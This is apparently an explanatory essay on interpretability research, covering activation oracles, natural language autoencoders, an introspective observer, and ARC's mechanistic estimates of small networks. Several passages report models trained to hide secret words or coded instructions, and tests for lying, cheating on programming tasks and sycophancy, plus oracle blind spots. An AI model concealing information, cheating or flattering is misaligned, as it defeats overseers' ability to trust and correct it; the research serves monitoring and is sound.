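Still, some perfect answers depend on only part of a model's detail. If the last step of a network limits its output to at most 1, a person who looks only at that step can be certain that no input will make the network output 5. Engineers could also design systems in which all the relevant information has to pass through a small component that people can check.

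A person also doesn't have to hold all the detail in their head at once. A computer can work through the cases, as Katz and colleagues' program did for small aircraft networks. The commenter's strict goal rules out delegating to another system, but a verification program whose method people understand requires much less trust than an oracle that explains nothing. This is probably the best response to the argument, although it offers little help with the hardest questions, such as whether a large language model will ever deceive its users. Nobody knows of one small component that would settle that question, and today's verification programs can't handle models of that size.

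Partial explanations can also be valuable, even when they don't provide perfect answers. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test reveals very little, whereas a proper debugger can show all at once that several assumptions were wrong. An explanation can suggest questions that nobody would have thought to ask, which Deutsch's oracle could not do.

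Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that pragmatic methods often find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which rewards a model for hiding the signal. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the underlying fault, and might be harder to evade. This commenter thought the work could succeed with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. The first commenter also wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to carry over to very different future systems, and mainly objected to setting a goal that is probably impossible.

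Some sceptics expect faithful explanations of AI systems to become too complex to be useful as the systems grow more complex. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without being discouraged. This is a good reason to expect progress but not short explanations, since biologists have learned a great deal about organisms without finding a short account of any whole one.

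### Explanations that hold only region by region

A mathematician commenting on the same essay asked whether researchers could divide all the relevant data into small regions and explain the model's mechanism in each, yet have no single explanation that covers every region.

Explanations of how a model behaves in each region of its inputs do, in one sense, always add up to an explanation of the whole model, because anyone could join them into a list of which one to use where. But the list might be far too long to count as a compact explanation. Consider a network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs. For all inputs that switch on the same set of ReLUs, the network's output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, so one formula describes it exactly. A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, such formulas. The test Bushnaq and colleagues apply to their components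 is meant to guard against this problem.

The mathematician was approaching the question with sheaves, a tool for studying when local descriptions fit together into a global one. Sometimes they don't, even though neighbouring descriptions agree. Suppose a network represents compass directions as points on a circle. Within any small range of directions, researchers could describe each point by a single number that rises steadily as the direction turns clockwise, and they could make the numbers agree where neighbouring ranges overlap. But after a full turn, the number would have risen by 360 while the direction was back where it started, so no single steadily rising number can describe the whole circle.

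A short global explanation still exists in this case, but it uses the concept of a circle instead of a single rising number. When regional explanations don't combine, researchers may be using the wrong concepts, or no short global explanation may exist. The regional explanations alone may not show which is true.

Regional explanations may be enough for an overseer to answer a question about one input, if the overseer can tell which region the input is in. Answering a universal question also requires showing that the regions cover every input. For example, an explanation of the 20-bit lock could be correct that 1,048,575 codes leave it shut, but omit the one code that opens it.

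## Tools that answer questions about a model's internal states

For questions about a single input, researchers increasingly use a second language model. They copy activations from the model they are studying and give them to the second model with a question in plain English. Unlike sparse autoencoders, these tools answer in sentences and accept any question, but they answer just as fluently when the activations don't contain the answer.

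### How an activation oracle works

To train such a tool, researchers need activations they already know something about, but activations don't come with labels saying what they mean. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt addressed this problem with a method called LatentQA. They recorded a model's activations during conversations in which it followed a known instruction, such as to act like a pirate. Because they knew the instruction, they also knew the answer to questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" and could train a second model to answer them from the activations.

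Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made the training far more varied and gave the tools their name. Their oracle is a copy of the target model (the model under study) with a small set of added weights, which are the only ones that training adjusts. To ask it about a film review, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on the review and record its activations at one layer, for example three lists of numbers from layer 18, one for each of three tokens.
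2. Write a prompt for the oracle that names the layer, includes three placeholder tokens and ends with a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt and, after its second layer, add one of the recorded lists to the oracle's own activations at each placeholder.
4. Let the oracle continue as usual and write its answer.

The addition in step 3 follows this formula:

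*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, *v* is the recorded activation, and ‖*h*‖ and ‖*v*‖ are their lengths. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 2), then *h* has length 5 and *v* points along the second axis, so the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The formula keeps the direction of *v* and discards its length, so activations from any layer are added at a scale the oracle can handle.

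The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. In most, it has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the recorded ones. Researchers can make as many of these examples as they like, because any text will do and nobody has to label it. The rest are LatentQA questions and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took only about 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

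### What the first oracles recovered

An oracle that reports the sentiment of a film review may only be recovering the words of the review. The more demanding tests therefore required information that was not in the text. In one, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without stating it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, but it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In a test on another model, which followed coded instructions and concealed them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

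Karvonen and colleagues found that, on three of four such tests, oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that only converse with the target model. People had tuned the rival methods' procedures by hand for each task. The oracle needed one question, although the researchers wrote two versions of the question for each test and kept the better one.

They also trained models on the lives of 100 invented people and gave each model a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for that person's favourite food, sport and so on, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The low scores are partly due to the test. The target models could answer more than 80% of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so they may not have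 stored the facts firmly.

An accuracy of 21% or 35% would not meet the question-answering standard for any serious purpose. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses because it was not trained to express doubt.

### Answers that pass through a bottleneck

Nobody can tell from an oracle's reply which part of an activation produced it. Predictive Concept Decoders, the December 2025 prototype from Steinhardt's group, are easier to inspect because the language model that answers the questions receives only a short list of concepts from the activations. If it replies that the user is a teenager but nothing on the list relates to age, a researcher has reason to doubt the reply.

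The language model can still confabulate, though, making plausible statements with no basis in the model it describes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) counts these decoders among the tools prone to this.

Natural language autoencoders use ordinary prose as the bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing *ĥ*. Training reduces the average error:

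*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The usual score is the share of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*L*₀, where *L* is the reconstructor's error and *L*₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If *L*₀ is 10 and *L* is 3, the pair explains 0.7 of the variance.

The reconstructor learns by direct correction, because each activation it produces can be compared with the correct one. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, because there is no correct description to compare its output with. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those from which the reconstructor most accurately recovers the activation. Unmodified copies of the target model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. After this step, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the main training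 raised this to 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't reward a description for being true or readable, so the two models could have learned a private code that hid the information in the choice and order of words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. However, the writing quality declined steadily during training, and some early runs that skipped the summaries ended up producing garbled text even as the score rose.

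A description of this kind is more compact than the activation it describes. It has at most about 500 tokens, or under 8,000 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000, while an activation of 5,000 numbers at 8 bits each takes 40,000 bits. But it covers only one activation, at one layer and one position in one text. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation, which is about the practical limit, could take 5 million tokens. None of those descriptions would explain how the model gets from one state to the next, and the verbaliser that writes them is as large as the target model. Natural language autoencoders therefore compress individual activations but do nothing towards the compact-explanation standard, because they give no account of the whole model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the method cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model uses.

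### Models that explain themselves

A separate tool may be unnecessary if a model can learn to report on itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own features and to predict what happens when an experimenter replaces some of their activations. A model explained its own computations better than a different model could, which suggests it has some privileged access to them.

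*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses this idea to catch bad behaviour. It adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model, as a third role in the conversation beside the user and the assistant. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to everything the assistant computed, whereas an oracle gets only the activations that someone copied out. The assistant has no access to the observer's questions or answers.

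Before the assistant replies, the observer must predict something about the reply, and the researchers determine the correct answer from five sampled replies. After a reply, the observer must identify a trait, such as a tone or persona, that came from an instruction it cannot see. Training rewards the observer only for accuracy about the assistant's behaviour.

The tests checked whether the assistant had changed an ethical judgement to please the user, lied, cheated on a programming task or let its own values sway an estimate. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of the behaviour gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

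| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant after honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The larger models in the last row learned from the same examples as the observer but did far worse, so the observer's advantage probably depends on sharing the assistant's weights. The paper concedes that the observer may still have only learned to predict the assistant's behaviour, without reading its internal states.

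The training also made the assistant easier to monitor by every other method on average, an unplanned effect whose cause is unclear. Asking the assistant what it had done scored 0.892 after the training.

These are the best results so far for a tool of this kind, but they cover only yes-or-no questions about one model. Some of the test sets were also small, and the one for cheating had only 40 cases. Nobody has checked the observer's free-form answers or tried it on a model with a hidden goal. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as the score of an outside model that read the transcript.

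### Vague, invented and borrowed answers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) published the most thorough criticism of the first oracles within months of their appearance, in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They tested the oracles on problems where a safety researcher might want help. In one exercise, they asked an oracle 77 questions about a model that was working through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. Another model judged 49.4% of the replies to be vague or generic. A reply that the model is "working through a calculation" is hard to call wrong, but it is too vague to be useful to the researcher.

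Other replies were specific but false. For a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's reply referred to the letters of the word "BANANA". When the researchers gave the target model a sum and asked the oracle what answer the target model was about to produce, the oracle repeatedly gave "10" and "12", whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

Even correct replies were often less impressive than they looked. The oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby text, so it can reconstruct the words around an activation and answer from those. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. If the target model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the phrase. The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge as a language model. When asked whether a Chinese model was concealing facts about Tiananmen Square,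 an oracle made from the same model could give a good answer without receiving any activations.

To rule out text inversion, the researchers wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a vital fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral stretches of text, like "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions, so the target model's situation differed while the words stayed the same. In 53 of the 54 cases the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions, and it never identified the missing fact.

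Some results were positive. When the researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it showed in the text. The oracle also did better with multiple-choice questions than with open-ended ones, though that test had only 15 questions.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Nanda, think some of these tests were too harsh. They looked at sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. The original oracle answered "No" to nearly every question about sycophancy, so it was right only half the time. But it leaned towards "No" less strongly when the true answer was "Yes", giving an AUROC of 0.83. They also found that an oracle given the last 50 activations instead of one was much better at explaining why a model was about to change its mind. These findings are a partial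 answer at best, because Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, and the puzzle results don't depend on how strongly the oracle leaned towards an answer.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simple rewordings changed the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" could give different results for the same activations. They also found an oracle's made-up claims harder to spot than a verbaliser's, because a question supplies material for a plausible story. The order of two options can also bias the answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its oracle twice whether a model believes it is in evaluation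 or in deployment, reversing the options the second time, and averages the results.

Better training has helped somewhat. On a benchmark that Bauer and colleagues built, where guessing scores 0, their changes to the original recipe raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. The biggest single gain came from better questions. The researchers had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that was hard to answer from the words of the first. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6% once the oracle had begun to make specific claims, and its answers also became less vague. The researchers still call the gain in capability marginal and say the main benefit is that the oracle is less frustrating to use.

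### Whether the oracle's confidence means anything

A tool that is right 40% of the time could still be useful if its users knew which answers were right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to identify the right answers. They used the secret-word game and four oracles, with 6,000 trials for each method.

Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle output "100" in almost every trial, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. A much better measure was how often the most common answer came up when the same question was asked 20 times with some randomness. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle rated its confidence at 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, while the repeated answers gave 75% for the right one and 10% for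 the wrong one.

If the researcher already has a list of possible answers, it is better still to measure how strongly the oracle favours each of them. This also made the answers themselves more accurate:

| Target model | Oracle writes its own answer | Oracle's favourite of 20 listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

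Most of the wrong written answers were blank or generic words like "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle still ranked the right word highest once the generic words were excluded. So the oracles had picked up more from the activations than their written answers showed. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no list of candidate words to offer, and in that case Torrielli and colleagues recommend repeated sampling.

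Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree improves reliability but leaves most questions unanswered. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues found that 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter would reduce wrong answers from 534 to about 11 and right answers from 466 to about 183.

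### Blind spots

Agreement between samples cannot expose a mistake that an oracle makes every time. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found such a mistake while testing whether an oracle becomes a specialist in a model by training on that model's activations.

They trained models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of those models. The oracles' accuracy differed most on models that readily gave hints and had been trained only on the game. On these models, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. The differences were smaller on models that refused to discuss the secret, where all the oracles were less accurate.

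A simple classifier could still find the word in the specialist oracle's own activations, but the oracle no longer included it in its answer. When the researchers undid the training in a group of middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in the answer again. They also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle with a blind spot for "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability, and the oracle with a blind spot for "moon" did the reverse.

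Companies could run into this problem because an oracle normally starts as a copy of the target model, including any unwanted trait the model has already acquired. In *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (August 2026), Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss its own model's fixation and detect the other's. A developer could avoid this by building the oracle from an earlier, unaffected copy, but some traits emerge gradually or during the first stage of training, so such a copy may not exist.

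### Ways to check an answer

The most direct check is to try the tool on a model organism, a model that researchers have given a known flaw or secret. Because they know the right answer, they can count the tool's mistakes. But the results vary greatly between organisms. Ordinary oracles have named secret words from 21% to 94% of the time, on different models with different training. Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. For one of the models that Torrielli and colleagues studied, the oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

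Narrow training can also leave patterns in the activations that are unusually easy to read, so some of the secret-keeping models in the original tests were trained mostly on ordinary conversation. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that results on model organisms depend strongly on how researchers made the models. A tool's success at uncovering an artificial secret is therefore weak evidence that it can find a flaw that developed by accident.

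Interventions test whether the model uses the information a tool reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The verbaliser's description at that point mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations with the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's state. When they made this change strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange.

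Putting the word "mouse" into a model's state might make it write "mouse" regardless of what it had been planning. Another experiment avoids this objection. The model's instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, then changed the activations to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit changed only what the description said about the reward. The behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

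A researcher can also compare methods that work differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that active entries in sparse autoencoders generally supported the verbaliser's descriptions, but only approximately, because the descriptions were often more specific than the entries. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common, because two oracles built from the same flawed model could agree and both be wrong.

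Natural language autoencoders make false claims at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce it. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description might get the subject right but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more often true than those that appeared once, and looking for this repetition is the easiest way to check a claim. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too erratic to settle individual cases.

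All of this evidence about repetition comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading the text. Users want claims about the model's processing from such a tool, and nobody has shown that repetition distinguishes true from false equally well for those claims.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

Critics say these tools don't provide the understanding that mechanistic research aims for and don't outperform methods that use fewer resources. The tools' builders largely agree with the first criticism. Karvonen and colleagues describe the oracle as a black box whose reasoning is hidden, and say that researchers who use it forgo building a cumulative understanding of how models work. A defender of the question-answering standard would accept this if the answers were good.

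The criticism about results is therefore more serious. Bauer and colleagues report that researchers can often learn as much from a model's written reasoning as from an oracle. The oracles they trained for particular tasks also consistently failed to beat linear probes, which detect a single property from a weighted sum of activations.

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from people who helped invent the tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. When asked to explain code containing a function that picks a random number, the model Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

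The researchers then gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials the agent could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and it still held after another AI system spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

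The reason seems to be that the tools' output rarely connects a cause with its effect. It usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Woodward holds that an explanation must tell people what would happen under an intervention. By that standard, the tools failed to explain these behaviours.

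Defenders of the tools reply that these are the wrong jobs for them. Anyone with access to the model can find out what an edit does by making it, as *Would this change your answer?* itself points out. The tools have done best where the transcript doesn't contain the answer, as with secret words, and where the researcher doesn't yet know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Its verbaliser's descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began, which led Anthropic to faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle. Bauer and colleagues add that the tools should matter more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

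This reply is convincing for the search for new hypotheses, which a researcher can then test by other means. It is less convincing as a defence of the answers themselves, because unreliable answers are hardest to check when a flaw is concealed. The failure to predict the effects of edits may be easier to fix. When the same researchers trained target models on the results of thousands of edits, the models became substantially better at predicting how new edits would change their own behaviour, including for kinds of prompt not covered in training.

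## Compact explanations found so far

Researchers have found short, accurate explanations for a few small networks and some parts of larger ones. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. The rule the network follows can be written on one line, although the network has more than 200,000 weights.

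### A rule for modular addition

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues worked out the rule in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda and Steinhardt were later on opposing sides of the December 2025 dispute.

They found that the network treats numbers as positions on dials. Imagine a dial with 113 marks and a hand that moves *k* marks for every unit, so that the number *a* turns the hand through an angle of 2π*ka*/113. The network uses several such dials, each with its own *k*, and works in three steps:

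1. It converts each input into the cosine and sine of its angle on every dial.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, roughly the sum over all the dials of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), and the highest score wins.

For 100 + 50 and *c* = 37, the bracket equals 113. That is a whole number of turns on every dial, so each cosine is 1. The wrong answer 38 gets 0.998 on a dial with *k* = 1, but only 0.71 on a dial with *k* = 14. The network used five dials, and no wrong answer scores high on all of them.

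A sum of five cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies badly damaged the network's performance, while removing any other did little or no harm. There are only 113² = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so the researchers could check every one. This explanation comes close to meeting the compact-explanation standard, because a reader can use the rule to derive the network's answers and to predict the effect of removing a frequency.

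The rule doesn't cover every network that does this task. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues later found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that a modest change to the architecture can produce a different method. Some networks take the midpoint between the two positions on a dial instead of multiplying cosines and sines. If the positions are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and the dial gives no information. The scores therefore depend on how far apart *a* and *b* are. This isn't true under the original rule, so researchers can use the difference to tell the methods apart. Some networks used both methods at once.

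The original explanation also had a gap. It showed that one layer of the network produces products of cosines and sines, but not how ReLUs, which cannot multiply, do this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues filled the gap for the midpoint method by showing that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle.

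Explanations of related networks, which learn to combine permutations, needed more serious correction. Two groups had proposed rival mechanisms, but Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both had missed. They tested their own explanation by using it to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy, and could not get a useful limit from either earlier explanation. An explanation can therefore have good experimental support and still leave out too much to account for a network's accuracy.

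### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Jacob Hilton works, has made this kind of test central to its definition of understanding. In January 2026 it published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* acknowledges the work on modular addition but says the field is not close to understanding these networks in ARC's stricter sense.

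In that sense, an explanation of a network is a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from the network's structure rather than from sampled runs. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, if a network has to choose between ten positions, someone who has not looked at it might estimate its accuracy at 10%.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example is estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and their scores add up to 40.

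Sampling would give an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that even and odd are equally likely and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. It would then count the 40 only for the numbers checked and give 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If these assumptions are wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that someone could find and add to the estimate. The rule is meant to guard against rare failures, which samples can easily miss.

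ARC scores mechanistic estimates in two ways. One compares their error with the computation they need. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, then an estimate from *N* random inputs has a mean squared error of

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

A good mechanistic method should have an error at least as low for the same amount of computation. ARC averages the error over many networks, because a method could be close on one network by luck.

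The other, surprise accounting, counts bits:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Checking a fact that was as likely to be false as true adds 1 bit to the total. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ adds about 11 bits. The second term is large if the network's accuracy is still surprising after the explanation. This resembles the two-part code for description length, except that the explanation has to account for the network's high accuracy, not every weight. ARC says a network is fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

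### The network with 10 parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is simply the smaller. It has two hidden neurons, *p* and *q*, which both start at 0. ARC's analysis led to a version with weights chosen by hand, which updates the neurons as follows each time it reads a number *x*:

*p*′ = ReLU(*x* − *p* + *q*)

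*q*′ = ReLU(−*x* + *p* − *q*)

After the second number, the score for the first position is *p* − *q* and the score for the second is *q* − *p*. For the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), this gives:

| Input | *p*, *q* after the first number | *p*, *q* after the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | second position |
| (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | first position |

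Both answers are correct. For any two numbers, the first score is the second number minus the first, and the second score is the first number minus the second. The hand-built network just subtracts, so it is right every time.

The trained network does almost the same thing. Its ReLUs divide the possible pairs of inputs (*x*₀, *x*₁) into six regions. Within each region, the second score minus the first is

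*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where both coefficients are positive but vary from region to region. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct one of the two coefficients is larger. The other two contain the line where *x*₀ = *x*₁, so there the coefficients have to be nearly equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

This small mismatch tilts the boundary between the network's two answers away from the correct line. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, or 1/2,048 in total. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution in which every direction is equally likely, so the predicted error rate is the total tilt divided by the 2π radians in a full circle. That gives about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of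 runs to be as precise.

The surprise accounting goes like this:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 parameters is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation was nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains after this. ARC judges that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of optimisation that selected the weights, because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal, but it has not measured that amount. The number of bits in the weights gives an upper limit, which would be 320 at 32 bits per weight. The claim of full understanding therefore depends partly on judgement, even for a network this small.

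### The networks with 32 and 432 parameters

ARC explained the first network by checking its regions one at a time. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps a network takes, so for larger networks an explanation of this kind would soon take up more bits than the weights. It would also require far more computation than sampling.

The 32-parameter network reads three numbers, has four hidden neurons and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to cover several similar cases with one calculation, which reduced the number of checks. The resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than for the smaller one. As before, the analysis helped researchers build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

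The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3% accurate. Checking regions was no longer practical, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles. It found two, numbered 2 and 4, that work almost independently of the rest. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of both neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the sequence 4, 9, 7, they behave like this:

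| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Together, the two neurons track the largest number so far. Three more neurons build on them. Neuron 6, for example, finds the largest number so far with one recent number left out, then subtracts the latest number.

The largest number in 4, 9, 7 is still 9 if you leave out the 4 or the 7, but it falls to 7 if you leave out the 9. The omission that changes the result therefore shows where the largest number is and what the second-largest is. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and is 99% accurate.

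But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be using the whole design. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. It left 11 of the 16 unexplained, most of which have many connections. Its descriptions of the other five are only approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC could not use these findings to estimate the network's accuracy adequately, so it counts the network as not understood.

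### Whether anyone has met the challenge

ARC invited other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which is very little for a modern computer. If the network's accuracy is 95.3%, an estimate of it from those runs would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation, on average over many versions of the network.

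Nobody appears to have done this yet. Two readers made progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that a simple formula closely fits the activations of four neurons. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. They had only a partial idea of how the weights produce the pattern, and had not looked at much of the rest of the network.

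The second reader, Keane, got further. When he set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests the smaller numbers cause its mistakes by interfering with the comparison between the top two. He also found that disabling almost any neuron did serious damage, and that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. In his account, the hidden state rotates as the network reads, so its angle shows how long ago a number appeared.

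Another commenter asked Keane to use this to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane replied with a calculation that first works out which ReLUs are active at each step. Once those are known, the rest of the network is linear and much easier to analyse. But the calculation needs a different linear formula for each of the 90 placements of the two largest numbers. Keane said he wasn't sure he had followed the brief, and he gave no accuracy estimate to compare with sampling.

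*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), an August talk about these networks, still described the target as "surprisingly difficult to achieve", and its abstract mentions no solution. Earlier that year, ARC wrote that mechanistic estimation is hard for trained networks "even for tiny models".

ARC's own strategy has been to start with networks that have random weights and learn to handle training afterwards. This has had some success on networks with many neurons per layer, where *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that a mechanistic method can be more efficient than sampling. As ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, the method starts from statistics that describe the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network.

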